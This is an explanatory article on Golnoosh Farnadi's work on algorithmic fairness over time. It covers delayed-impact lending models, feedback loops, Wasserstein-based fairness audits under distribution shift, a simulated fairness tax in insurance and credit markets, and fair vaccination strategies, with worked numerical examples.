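# Golnoosh Farnadi on fairness over time, feedback loops and distribution shift

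## Why a decision that is fair today can be unfair later

Golnoosh Farnadi is a computer scientist who studies algorithmic fairness, which concerns whether automated decisions about things such as loans, jobs and school places treat groups of people equitably. She is an assistant professor at McGill University and an adjunct professor at Université de Montréal. Mila, Quebec's AI institute, also lists her in its profile as a core academic member, a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and a visiting researcher at Google. She founded the EQUAL lab ("EQuity & EQuality Using AI and Learning algorithms") at Mila and McGill. Her doctorate, finished in 2017, was on profiling social media users, and she told Davidson (2021), in *Reducing discrimination and bias in AI*, that she changed subject after companies wanted her software for hiring. By her own account, she held a postdoctoral fellowship in Montréal from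 2018 to 2020 on "fairness-aware sequential decision making under uncertainty". The project summary from IVADO, the data-science institute that funded the fellowship, described a planned system that "breaks negative/positive feedback loops", so her interest in the subject goes back to about five years before the 2023 workshop on fairness over time that she helped organize.

Most research on algorithmic fairness is static, meaning that it evaluates a system at one moment, on one dataset, and treats the population as fixed. Long-term fairness, also called dynamic fairness, concerns a period in which decisions, people and data affect one another. A system that is fair by the static standard can become unfair over time, as simple arithmetic can show.

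### Two fairness metrics

A group fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats two groups. Call the groups A and B, write D = 1 when a bank approves an applicant, and Y = 1 when the applicant would repay. Demographic parity asks for equal approval rates:

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

Equal opportunity asks for equal approval rates among the qualified, here the people who would repay:

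P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B)

In each case the metric is the gap between the left side and the right side, and zero is a pass.

A decision can satisfy demographic parity but violate equal opportunity. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in group A and 80 in group B would repay. If the bank approves 40 applicants from each group, all of whom would repay, demographic parity holds. But the bank has approved 80% of the qualified applicants in A and only 50% of those in B, so equal opportunity fails by 30 percentage points.

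Computing either number means treating two things as fixed: how many people in each group have each credit score, and how likely a person with a given score is to repay. Neither formula includes what happens after the decision, so a loan that pays for a training course and a loan that ends in default both count as one approval.

### A loan policy that passes and does harm

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, added the missing term. In their model a bank picks a cutoff score for each group, lends to everyone above it, and then the borrowers' scores move once. In their simulations a borrower who repays gains 75 points and a borrower who defaults loses 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

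75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is positive only if p is above 2/3. At p = 0.8 the borrower gains 30 points on average. At p = 0.6 the borrower loses 15.

The bank also has a break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, its expected profit on a loan with repayment probability p is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, in units of that earning, so it makes money only when p is above 0.8. A profit-maximizing bank therefore stops lending well before its loans start to hurt the average borrower. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that unconstrained lending never lowers a group's mean score as long as the bank's break-even probability is higher than the borrower's. But a fairness constraint can push the bank to lend below its cutoff, and those loans can lower the group's mean score.

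In an invented example, 20 of every 100 applicants in group A repay with probability 0.8, 50 repay with probability 0.6, and the other 30 are worse risks. In group B, 70 of every 100 repay with probability 0.9 and the rest are poor risks. A bank that lends to every applicant on whom it expects to at least break even approves 20% of A and 70% of B. Group A's mean score rises by 6 points, because 20 of every 100 applicants get loans and their scores rise by 30 points on average.

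Now a regulator requires equal approval rates, and the bank complies by approving 70% of A as well. The demographic parity gap falls from 50 percentage points to zero. The 50 new loans lower their borrowers' scores by 15 points each on average, or 750 points in total. The good loans add only 600 points, so group A's mean score drops by 1.5 points. Group B's gain is the same as before, so the score gap between the groups is wider than it would have been without the rule.

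A bank can comply by lending more to A or less to B, and which is cheaper depends on the size of the groups. In this example, the bank loses one unit on each extra loan to A and forgoes half a unit on each loan it withdraws from B, so lending more to A is cheaper whenever A makes up less than a third of the population. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that when the disadvantaged group is small enough, its approval rate ends up high enough to harm the group.

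They also distinguish active harm, where the group's mean score falls, from relative harm, where the score ends lower than it would have under plain profit-seeking, even if it rises. If the common approval rate in the example had been 50%, group A would have gained 1.5 points instead of 6, which is only relative harm.

Liu and colleagues ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with one group of Black and one of white non-Hispanic borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a good loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's mean score, while equal opportunity and plain profit-seeking did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the policies lowered it. The score distributions and repayment rates are real, but the model assumes that a score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default, and the study did not track real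 borrowers under a fairness rule. The result shows that a policy can satisfy a fairness metric and still do damage under plausible conditions, but it gives little indication of how often that happens.

### When the same constraint helps

If the 50 middling applicants in group A of the invented example repay with probability 0.7 instead of 0.6, each gains 7.5 points on average from a loan. The bank still loses money on them and would reject them without the equal-approval rule. Group A's mean score rises by 9.75 points with the rule, compared with 6 without it. A loan to any applicant whose repayment probability is between 2/3 and 0.8 raises the applicant's score on average but loses the bank money. If a default costs the bank ten times the profit from a repaid loan, its break-even point rises to about 0.91 and more applicants fall in this range.

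Liu and colleagues prove that such cases exist for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. They add another case, which may be more common in practice, where the bank underestimates group A's scores and so lends too little to that group. A constraint that increases lending then corrects part of the mistake. The paper describes settings where demographic parity harms and equal opportunity helps, and settings where the reverse is true, so equal opportunity is not reliably the safer choice, though it was in the credit data.

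These results depend heavily on the assumption that applicants whom the bank refuses keep their old scores. Suppose instead that a refusal lowered an applicant's score by 20 points, perhaps because they couldn't repair their car and lost their job. Then a loan at p = 0.6, with its expected loss of 15 points, would do less harm than a refusal, and the conclusion about the equal-approval rule in the first example would be reversed. Liu and colleagues give a version of their formula with a term for the people refused, but their simulations leave it out.

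*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adapts the same lending model and reaches a more favourable result. The bank minimizes (1 − λ) times its own loss plus λ times unfairness, and a higher λ can reduce both its loss and unfairness once each policy has changed the population it serves. If fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group without cutting anyone's approval rate, a high enough λ achieves this whenever lending to disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point leads to a smaller later loss on them than refusing them would. If fairness means equality between the groups, which the bank may also reach by approving fewer people in the advantaged group, the bank's gain on the disadvantaged group must also outweigh its loss on the advantaged one.

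If the bank measures its performance by accuracy, counting both refusals of good borrowers and loans to bad ones as errors, its results can improve because people have become less qualified, since people who are almost certain to default are easy to classify. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a gain for the decision-maker is also a gain for the people it decides about.

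So whether a fairness constraint helps or harms depends on the dynamics. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) likewise reports that constraints can help, harm or make no difference in studies of hiring, lending and education. One response is to drop the static metric and aim at the later outcome. Liu and colleagues describe a bank that maximizes group A's score gain subject to a cap on lost profit. In their example, the bank would lend to applicants at 0.7 if the cap allowed, but never to those at 0.6. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) built a learning algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a model with unfair delayed effects below a limit the user sets. Unlike a static metric, both approaches need information about how decisions affect later outcomes.

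### Shift from outside and shift from the system itself

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is used on. Its causes fall into two groups that need different remedies.

Some shifts are not caused by the model. A recession can lower the repayment chance of people with a given credit score from 0.8 to 0.6. If a bank keeps the same cutoffs, its loans to these people now lower their scores by 15 points on average, where they used to raise them by 30. The bank's demographic parity gap can stay the same, because approval rates do not depend on who repays. Similarly, if a hospital adopts a diagnostic model built on data from another hospital, whose patients were younger, the gap in error rates between men and women can differ from the published one.

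Other shifts come from the system's own decisions. In the lending model, the bank's loans change the scores it will see when the same people apply again. If its later decisions depend on those changed scores, the process is a feedback loop. The best-known example is policing. Police send more patrols to a district, the patrols record more crime there, and the larger record is used to justify more patrols. Researchers often model this with a Pólya urn, a jar from which someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one black ball, the long-run share of red is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. In the same way, two districts with identical crime can end up with very different numbers of patrols because of a few chance differences early on.

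How fast such a gap changes depends on the algorithm. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared several predictive policing algorithms over many days of simulated patrols in Baltimore. Long-term kernel density estimation, which smooths past crimes into a map, had the slowest-changing gap between neighbourhoods in three quarters of the scenarios, but the slowest-changing racial gap in police presence in only half.

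An outside shift replaces the original data distribution P with another distribution Q, which is the same whatever the model's parameters θ are. A self-caused shift replaces P with D(θ), a distribution that depends on those parameters. An auditor can prepare for an outside shift by checking a fairness metric on many candidate Qs before deployment, which is roughly what audits based on Wasserstein distance do. For a self-caused shift, the auditor also needs an account of how people respond to decisions, because every repair to the model changes θ and with it the data. Real systems mix the two kinds of shift, and it may be impossible to tell from the lender's records alone whether defaults are rising because of a recession or because of last year's loans.

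### How researchers divide the field

*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey by Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), sorts this literature into four problem settings. The largest is dynamic modelling, where researchers specify how an environment evolves and look for a policy that stays fair over many rounds, often with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Delayed impact covers effects that appear only after a lag, and the standard example is Liu and colleagues' lending model. Performative prediction is the D(θ) framework, in which deployment is the only source of change. Distribution shift, in the survey's narrower sense, covers data that drift for reasons such as macroeconomic trends, without feedback from the model. Gohar and colleagues note that the settings overlap, except for distribution shift.

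The survey also collects attempts to define fairness over time. One of them shows that decisions can be fair in each month but unfair over a longer period, even if nobody's score changes. Suppose a bank satisfies equal opportunity in each of two months. In the first month, money is tight and it approves 20% of qualified applicants from each group, 20 of 100 in A and 2 of 10 in B. In the second, it approves everyone qualified, 10 of 10 in A and 100 of 100 in B. Over the two months together, the bank has approved 27% of the qualified people in A and 93% of those in B. Xu and colleagues, whose measure the survey describes, avoid this problem by dividing total approvals by total qualified applicants over the whole period.

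Fairness over time is easier to define than to achieve. Gohar and colleagues list complex real-world dynamics and limited access to demographic data among the field's main open problems. They also note that reinforcement learning needs large amounts of data and often does not suit real settings. Researchers still know little about the tension between being fair at every step and being fair over the whole period.

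## Mathematical audits of fairness when the data change

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, propose replacing the ordinary value of a group fairness metric with the largest value it could take on any data close to the observed data. This lets an auditor who has only one dataset work out how unfair a model might look on slightly different data.

They argue that ordinary fairness metrics vary too much to support an audit. To show this, they trained 10,000 classifiers, each on 1,000 records drawn at random from a benchmark dataset, and computed each classifier's fairness gaps. They also trained a single classifier and recomputed its gaps on 10,000 fresh samples. The gaps varied widely in both experiments, especially on HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset.

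Some of this is ordinary sampling noise. If a model approves half of each group and the sample has 500 people from each, the standard error of the gap is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or about 0.03. A model with no true gap will then show one above 0.06 about one time in twenty. A confidence interval accounts for this noise, but it describes the population that the sample came from, and next year's applicants may come from a different one.

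### The largest gap within a given distance

The method works for any metric that is a difference between two approval rates:

F = P(D = 1 | S₀) − P(D = 1 | S₁)

Here S₀ and S₁ are sets of people defined by their group and true outcome. For demographic parity, they are groups A and B. For equal opportunity, they are the people in A and in B who would repay. Equalized odds requires equal approval rates both among people who would repay and among people who would default. This gives two differences, and the auditor keeps the larger. A metric that conditions on the decision, such as the repayment rate among approved applicants, does not fit this form.

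Closeness here means Wasserstein distance, the least average movement of data points needed to turn one distribution into another. The Wasserstein ball of radius δ contains every distribution within distance δ of the observed data. A model satisfies ε-Wasserstein Distributional Fairness if

|F(Q)| ≤ ε for every distribution Q in the ball

δ is the furthest the data may shift, and ε is the largest gap the auditor will accept. Ehyaei and colleagues put an infinite cost on changing anyone's group or true outcome, so only other features, such as income or credit score, can change. The proportion of people with each combination of group and outcome stays fixed.

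The definition also has an exponent q. With q = 1, the distance is the average movement. With q = 2, which the experiments use, it is the root mean square, so long moves count more. With q = ∞, nobody may move further than δ.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in each of two groups and approves 50 in A and 47 in B, a gap of 0.03 in approval rates. Moving an applicant changes the gap only if the applicant crosses the cutoff. To widen the gap while moving applicants as little as possible, the auditor looks for approved applicants in B just above the cutoff and rejected applicants in A just below it.

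Suppose the four applicants closest to the cutoff are approved applicants in B, each 0.02 above it on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving these four across the cutoff leaves 43 approvals in B and raises the gap to 0.07. The total movement is 0.08, an average of only 0.0004 over all 200 applicants. With q = 1 and a radius of 0.0004, the ordinary gap is therefore 0.03 and the worst-case gap is 0.07.

The general calculation follows the same steps. The auditor finds each person's distance to the model's decision boundary, using one formula for a linear model and a numerical search for a nonlinear one. Moving a person across the boundary uses an amount of the budget equal to that distance raised to the power q, and it adds more to the gap between groups when the person belongs to a smaller group. The auditor selects crossings in order of how much they add to the gap per unit of budget, until the budget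 runs out. This greedy rule gives the exact answer because a distribution can move a fraction of a person's weight. The auditor then repeats the calculation with the groups swapped and keeps the larger gap. Sorting the crossings is fast even for large datasets, so finding the distances takes most of the computation. Ehyaei and colleagues call the procedure DRUNE, for "distributionally robust unfairness estimator".

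### Why people near the cutoff matter

If the nearest useful crossings in the example were 0.2 away instead of 0.02, the same budget would allow only 0.4 of a crossing, and the worst-case gap would be 0.034. The two banks have the same ordinary gap, but small changes in the data can more than double it at the bank with the nearer crossings.

Ehyaei and colleagues prove bounds for both situations. When there is an empty margin of width s on each side of the cutoff, the groups are equal in size and q = 1, the gap can rise by at most 2δ/s. This gives 0.04 for the first bank and 0.004 for the second. When people are spread right up to the cutoff, those closest to it can cross by moving very little. Moving everyone in a band of width t across the cutoff changes the decisions for a number of people proportional to t, but the total distance moved is proportional to t², because people in a narrower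 band also have less far to go. The rise in the gap is therefore proportional to the square root of δ, so a radius 100 times smaller reduces the rise only tenfold.

The gap is most sensitive to small movements when many people score exactly at the cutoff. If 20 approved applicants in B had the same borderline score, an arbitrarily small movement would change them all from approved to rejected and add 0.2 to the gap. To exclude this, the theory assumes that the density of people near the boundary is limited and that the model's score changes at some minimum rate there. Real records often list age in whole years and education in a few levels, so many people can share a score and the density assumption may fail. The worst-case calculation still works without that assumption, but the statistical guarantee relies on it.

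Small groups make the problem worse, because each person who crosses the boundary changes a small group's approval rate by more. Ehyaei and colleagues show that when q = ∞, the gap rises by at most the share of the population within δ of the boundary, divided by the smaller group's share of the population. If 1% of people are that close, the limit is 0.02 for two equal groups and 0.2 when the smaller group is 5% of the population. Equal opportunity counts only a group's qualified members, so the relevant group is even smaller.

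### What the finite-sample guarantee promises

The auditor builds the ball around a sample but wants to learn about the population. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, with a probability the auditor chooses, the worst-case gap computed from the sample is at least as large as the model's actual gap in the population. This holds for every model in the family at once, so unlike an ordinary confidence interval for a single fixed model, it stays valid when a developer has picked the model after looking at the same data.

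One condition of the theorem is that the sample is large enough for the radius δ to exceed α/√N, where N is the number of records and α depends on the confidence level and on how flexible the model family is. The main experiment uses 1,000 records and a radius of 0.01, so it meets this condition only if α is below about 0.32. The published formula for α multiplies a measure of the family's complexity by at least 96, so the theorem probably does not apply to the experiment. The theorem also excludes families containing a model that already approves everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other.

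A larger limitation is that Ehyaei and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee under distribution shift, but the inequality concerns the gap in the population the sample came from, before any shift. An auditor could cover shifted populations by enlarging the radius. If the sample lies within r of its population, then every distribution within δ of that population lies within δ + r of the sample. But r shrinks slowly when there are many features; with ten, halving r takes about 1,000 times as much data. The sample would also need exactly the same proportions of groups and outcomes as the population, since the method treats datasets with different proportions as infinitely far apart.

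A companion result limits how pessimistic the audit can be. With enough data, the worst-case gap computed from the sample is at most the worst-case gap in the population at the slightly larger radius δ + α/√N.

### The experiments

Ehyaei and colleagues used eight public datasets. Adult and ACS Income contain American census records, used to predict income for men and women. HELOC is used to compare the credit risk of older and younger applicants, and Bank Marketing to predict which older and younger customers will open a term deposit. Heritage Health and MEPS cover hospital stays and medical spending by sex, Law School covers bar exam results by race, and CelebA covers whether male and female celebrities are smiling in photographs. The classifiers were logistic regression, linear and non-linear support vector machines (which separate two classes with as wide a margin as they can) and a small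 neural network. The resampling tests also included gradient boosting and AdaBoost, which both combine many simple models.

The test of the worst-case gap used only HELOC and support vector machines. In each of 10,000 runs, Ehyaei and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 records, then compared the gap in those records, the worst-case gap for a ball around them, and the gap in the full dataset, which stood in for the true gap. The worst-case gap, which is meant to be an upper bound, was usually above the true gap, and it approached the gap in the 1,000 records as the ball's radius shrank. The paper plots the comparison but gives no average for either gap, so it is hard to tell how much a typical audit result would change.

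It is also unclear which radius the experiment used, because its description gives δ = 0.01 and the table of settings gives 0.001. With q = 2 the budget depends on δ², so the two values give budgets that differ by a factor of 100. If there were 500 people in each group and all the useful crossings were 0.02 away, a radius of 0.01 would allow 250 crossings and raise the gap by 0.5, which would make the result useless as a certificate. A radius of 0.001 would allow two and a half crossings and raise the gap by 0.005, so the result would hardly differ from the ordinary metric.

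The test also involves no distribution shift, because the samples and the "true" population come from the same dataset. The experiment shows that the worst-case gap protects against sampling error, but it gives no evidence about a model that a bank trains in one year and uses in another.

### Choosing the radius

The mathematics gives a lower limit on the radius for a given sample size, but it can't determine how far next year's data will move. In the worked example, a bank with a tolerance of 0.05 passes at a radius of 0.0001, which allows one crossing and gives a gap of 0.04, but fails at 0.0004. A bank that chooses its own radius can therefore choose whether it passes. The radius also depends on units, since rescaling a feature changes every distance that involves it. An auditor could measure how far the data moved between past years as a guide, although a recession may move them further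 than any recent year did.

The worst case may also be far from anything likely to happen, because it moves only the people whose crossing the cutoff widens the gap. Suppose that a recession lowers all 200 scores in the example by 0.02, and that group A also has four approved applicants within 0.02 of the cutoff. Each group loses four approvals and the gap stays at 0.03, although the average movement is fifty times the radius that produced a gap of 0.07. A large worst-case gap therefore shows only that some nearby distribution has a large gap, though a small one is good evidence of stability against the shifts in the ball.

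The worst-case gap is pessimistic, so using it as a constraint in training can make a classifier less useful. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that a non-constant classifier can meet any tolerance, but the one in their proof approves practically everyone the shifted data could contain, which makes it useless to a lender.

One remedy is to leave implausible shifts out. The same three researchers, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, had earlier worked on individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar outcomes. Their 2024 NeurIPS paper, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, formulates this as a limit on the distance between two people's outcomes, which may be at most a constant L times the distance between the people. It combines this requirement with Wasserstein balls and a structural causal model, a set of equations that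 gives each variable as a function of its causes. A 2025 paper listed under Farnadi's name in ML Anthology, *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, uses causal structure to design the ball itself.

Causal structure can help because features do not change independently. If income partly determines savings, a fall in income should usually reduce savings, so a distribution in which incomes collapse while savings stay the same is unlikely. An ordinary distance between distributions ignores this dependence. A causal distance can treat the fall in savings as a consequence and count only the fall in income. The auditor then needs to know which features cause which, and a wrong causal model could exclude the shift that actually happens.

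### Shifts outside the ball

Some common shifts are outside the ball at any radius, because the method fixes the proportion of each group that would repay. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies the opposite case, where these proportions change but the distribution of features within each combination of group and outcome stays the same. In its example, a hospital has a model from 2019, and a disease has since become more common in one group.

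They prove that equalized odds survives such a shift exactly, since it compares people with the same true outcome. Demographic parity generally does not. If π is the share of a group that would repay, its approval rate is

π × (approval rate among those who would repay) + (1 − π) × (approval rate among those who would default)

Suppose half of each group would repay, and a model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default in both groups. Each group's approval rate is then 50%. If the share who would repay falls to 30% in group B, its approval rate becomes 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. The demographic parity gap goes from zero to 12 percentage points with no change to the model. An audit using the Wasserstein ball would not have covered this case. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model with any predictive power can satisfy demographic parity both before and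 after such a shift only if the changes in the two groups are in one particular ratio.

They also show how to estimate the new error rates and fairness gaps from old labelled data and new unlabelled data, and how to reset the cutoffs to restore demographic parity. This is useful to a lender that must wait years to learn who defaults. The method assumes that only the proportions have changed. Their experiments use synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

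Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, allow for a wider range of shifts. They give each group its own shift budget, which limits how much its features and outcomes can change. In one version of their bound, unfairness can rise by at most the sum of each group's budget times its sensitivity. A group's sensitivity is the fastest rate at which unfairness can grow as that group's data shift. If the sensitivity is 2 for both groups and the budgets are 0.01 and 0.03, unfairness can rise by at most 0.08. Separate budgets are useful when one group's circumstances are much less stable than the other's.

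The sensitivity has to be finite for this to work. If the auditor measures shift by average movement and people are spread right up to the cutoff, the gap grows with the square root of the movement. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so the bound is useless. Chen and colleagues therefore work out bounds for particular metrics and kinds of shift. They also compare the bounds with changes in American census data between 2014 and 2018, a test of shift over time that the HELOC experiment lacks. They report that they could estimate useful bounds even where their simplifying assumptions held only approximately. But someone still has to choose the budgets, as with the radius.

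Chen and colleagues intend their bound to cover shifts that the model itself causes, such as loan applicants changing their applications to suit a lender's rules. A worst-case bound covers these shifts as long as they stay within the budget, and the auditor doesn't need a theory of how people respond. The shift may even resemble the worst case. Applicants just below a cutoff gain most from a small improvement, and if those in the better-off group can make one more easily, they will cross first and widen the gap.

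A feedback loop makes it harder to stay within the budget. If each round of decisions can move the data by δ, ten rounds can move them by 10δ, and a certificate for the first ball may no longer apply after the second round. Each time the bank retrains its model, the boundary moves too, so the auditor has to compute the worst-case gap again. The bound also can't be used to determine whether the decisions leave people better or worse off. That requires a model of how people respond, such as the lending model of Liu and colleagues.

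## Simulations in which decisions change the population

To study how people respond to decisions over time, researchers often write rules for how people, firms or a disease react, then simulate different policies and compare the results. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) explain why other methods fall short for studying lending. A credit dataset records what happened under one approval rule, so it can't show how applicants would have reacted to another. A live trial could show this, but the lender would have to use rules it expects to harm people. A simulation avoids both problems, but its results follow from the rules the researchers chose.

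### A tax on unequal access

Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, simulate markets where firms charge people different prices according to their risk, such as health insurance and consumer credit. Farnadi is the last of the five authors. High prices push some people out of these markets, and the paper asks whether a tax could narrow the gap between income groups. The tax comes from a social planner, a learning program in the role of a regulator. Each round of the simulation has four steps:

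1. The planner sets a tax schedule. It divides the fairness scale from 0 to 1 into 20 brackets and chooses a tax rate on profit for each.
2. Each firm sets a price for each income group to maximize its own profit after tax. Firms adjust until none can gain by changing its prices alone.
3. Consumers buy from one of the firms or go without. The value of an offer to a consumer is α − βp, where α is the worth of the product, p is the price and β is the group's sensitivity to price. Better offers attract more people, but the choice is partly random.
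4. The planner receives a score based on profits and on the gap between groups. It then tries a different schedule, and the firms respond with new prices.

The planner repeats this for two million training steps.

The group fairness metric is the largest difference between any two income groups in the share of people who go without, and the fairness score is one minus that gap. If 5% of high-income people and 25% of low-income people have no insurance, fairness is 0.8. The planner tries to maximize

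(average profit per firm after tax) × (fairness score)

minus a penalty for departing from a simple linear schedule, in which a firm's tax rate is roughly one minus its own fairness score. The penalty keeps the schedule easy to understand and gives sensible rates in brackets that firms rarely reach during training.

A firm's score depends on the gap between groups in the share of people who buy from that firm. Thibodeau and colleagues prove that if each of n firms has a gap of at most ε, the market-wide gap is at most nε, since the firms' gaps can at worst add up. This is why they tax each firm separately. The bound is useful when there are few firms. In a run where the planner maximized fairness alone, each of two insurers had a gap of 0.053 and the market-wide gap was 0.105, almost equal to the limit. With five lenders, the largest firm-level gap was 0.237, which put the limit above 1,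 the largest gap possible, while the actual market-wide gap was 0.209.

### How the tax changes prices

A flat tax on profit would not change firms' prices, because the prices that maximize profit also maximize 60% of it. The schedule works only if firms take into account that their prices affect their tax rate.

Suppose an insurer has 100 high-income and 100 low-income potential customers. It sells to 90 of the first group and 50 of the second, at a profit of 2 each, and earns 280. If it cut the low-income price, 70 low-income people would buy at a profit of 0.5 each, and it would earn 215. Without a tax, it keeps the higher price, and the gap between the groups' purchase rates is 40 percentage points. The price cut would reduce the gap to 20 points. With a tax rate equal to the gap, the insurer would keep 60% of 280, or 168, at the higher price and 80% of 215, or 172, at the lower one,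 so it would earn more by cutting the price.

But the insurer can also narrow the gap by losing high-income customers. If it raises their price until only 70 buy, at a profit of 2.5 each, it earns 275 before tax and keeps 220. This is more profitable than cutting the low-income price or doing both. The fairness score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, while the number of people with insurance falls from 140 to 120.

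### Results in two markets

Both simulated markets have 1,000 consumers: 200 with high incomes, 520 with middle incomes and 280 with low incomes. Low-income consumers cost firms more to serve because they are more likely to make claims or default. They are also the most sensitive to price in the insurance market, which has two firms. In the credit market, which has five firms, high-income consumers are the most sensitive to price because they can pay cash or borrow elsewhere.

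Thibodeau and colleagues compared the learned tax with a free market, the linear tax and a cartel whose members maximize their joint profit. They measured profit after tax, relative to the cartel's profit.

| Market and policy | Profit | Fairness | Share going without | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, free market | 0.697 | 0.821 | 13.7% | 0.572 |
| Insurance, linear tax | 0.642 | 0.895 | 12.0% | 0.575 |
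| Insurance, learned tax | 0.707 | 0.895 | 12.1% | 0.633 |
| Insurance, cartel | 1.000 | 0.851 | 33.5% | 0.851 |
| Credit, free market | 0.630 | 0.660 | 17.3% | 0.416 |
| Credit, linear tax | 0.551 | 0.712 | 15.9% | 0.392 |
| Credit, learned tax | 0.622 | 0.767 | 21.8% | 0.477 |
| Credit, cartel | 1.000 | 0.709 | 39.5% | 0.709 |

In insurance, the learned tax raised the welfare score by 11% over the free market and cut the gap between groups from about 18 percentage points to 10.5. But the linear tax benefited consumers just as much. Thibodeau and colleagues attribute the learned tax's higher welfare score to lower rates in the brackets where the firms ended up. The score leaves out what the government could do with the revenue, so a tax cut raises the score even if prices and purchases stay the same.

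In credit, the learned tax raised fairness by 16% and welfare by 15%, but 45 more people in every 1,000 went without credit. Fewer low-income people dropped out than in the free market, but more middle- and high-income people did. The insurer in the example above had the same incentive.

The cartel has the highest welfare score in both markets, even though a third or more of consumers go unserved. The score increases with profit and equality between groups but does not include how many people are served or what they pay. Thibodeau and colleagues point out that their fairness metric can improve when everyone is more equally excluded. They suggest comparing consumer surplus instead, the value people get from a purchase beyond its price.

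The planner reached similar results in five training runs on the same market. The run that maximized fairness alone reached 0.895 in insurance and 0.791 in credit, so the learned tax was at or near the highest fairness the planner could find. But the researchers chose the costs and price sensitivities for each income group, and the paper gives no results for other values. The simulated free market leaves 13.7% of people uninsured, compared with 7.9% of working-age Americans in the census data the paper cites. It's therefore hard to say whether the gains of 11% and 15% would hold under a more realistic calibration.

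The feedback loop is also limited, because the planner accounts for only the immediate result of each schedule, and consumers' incomes, risks and preferences never change. For example, someone who goes without insurance does not become sicker and more expensive to insure the following year. An earlier version, *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2024), let one of its planners change taxes and subsidies over time, but its four firms did not compete. The 2025 version adds competition and a third consumer group, and drops the subsidies.

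### Choosing whom to vaccinate

A vaccination campaign changes the population directly, because protecting one neighbourhood affects who becomes infected elsewhere. Neophytou, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Promoting Fair Vaccination Strategies Through Influence Maximization*, simulated the first weeks of Covid-19 in the Philadelphia, New York and Chicago metropolitan areas. They used mobile-phone location data from the company SafeGraph to build networks linking neighbourhoods to public places such as restaurants and gyms. Each network covers 6 to 10 million people and records how many residents of each neighbourhood visit each place every hour. The simulated disease spreads in these places and within neighbourhoods.

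The simulation has enough vaccine for 5% of the population. To decide where to use it, Neophytou and colleagues adapted influence maximization, a method for finding the members of a social network who would spread a message furthest. Their algorithm simulates an outbreak from each neighbourhood and picks the neighbourhood whose outbreak causes the most infections per resident. It then keeps adding the neighbourhood that would increase the spread most, until the vaccine runs out. Some versions reserve vaccine for each racial or income group in proportion to its size. Others give more weight to infections in neighbourhoods with older residents, for whom the disease is deadlier.

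They compared these strategies with no vaccination, random vaccination and vaccinating the oldest neighbourhoods first. All the influence-based strategies prevented more infections than random or oldest-first vaccination in all three areas. The reductions were only a few percent, but in Philadelphia a 5% reduction meant about 18,000 fewer infections. Reserving vaccine for each group caused few extra infections. Under the oldest-first strategy, Black residents of Philadelphia had about 6,000 more infections than expected from their share of the population. Reserving vaccine by race brought each racial group's infections closest to its share of the population.

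The best compromise between race, income and age differed by area. It combined age weights with racial shares in Philadelphia and New York, and with income shares in Chicago. A city that copied another's strategy could therefore lose some of the benefit.

This simulation has a firmer empirical basis than the pricing one, because Neophytou and colleagues used real movement data and fitted the disease model to real case counts. But the movements were recorded in March and early April 2020, so vaccinated people in the simulation do not start going out more. The model also leaves out vaccine hesitancy, which could matter a lot if it is common in the neighbourhoods the algorithm selects.

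### Designing a policy for its long-run result

Unlike the previous two studies, *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* gives a method for finding a policy that stays fair indefinitely. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023) presented it at the 2023 workshop that Farnadi helped organize. A simple example with two states, qualified and unqualified, illustrates the method.

Suppose that in each period an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability a, and a qualified person loses the qualification with probability b. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, the share in the next period is

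(1 − b)q + a(1 − q)

The share stops changing when as many people gain the qualification as lose it, so a(1 − q) = bq, which gives

q = a/(a + b)

With b = 0.1, the long-run share is 67% if a = 0.2 and 50% if a = 0.1. It does not depend on the starting share. With a = 0.2, a group that starts at 20% rises to 34%, then 44%, then 51%, and eventually 67%. A group that starts at 90% eventually falls to 67%.

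A one-off subsidy therefore has no permanent effect. If a programme lifts the group with a = 0.1 from 50% to 67% qualified, a fifth of the remaining gain disappears each period, and less than two percentage points are left after ten periods. To keep the group at 67%, a policy has to change the probabilities, for instance by raising a to 0.2 or lowering b to 0.05.

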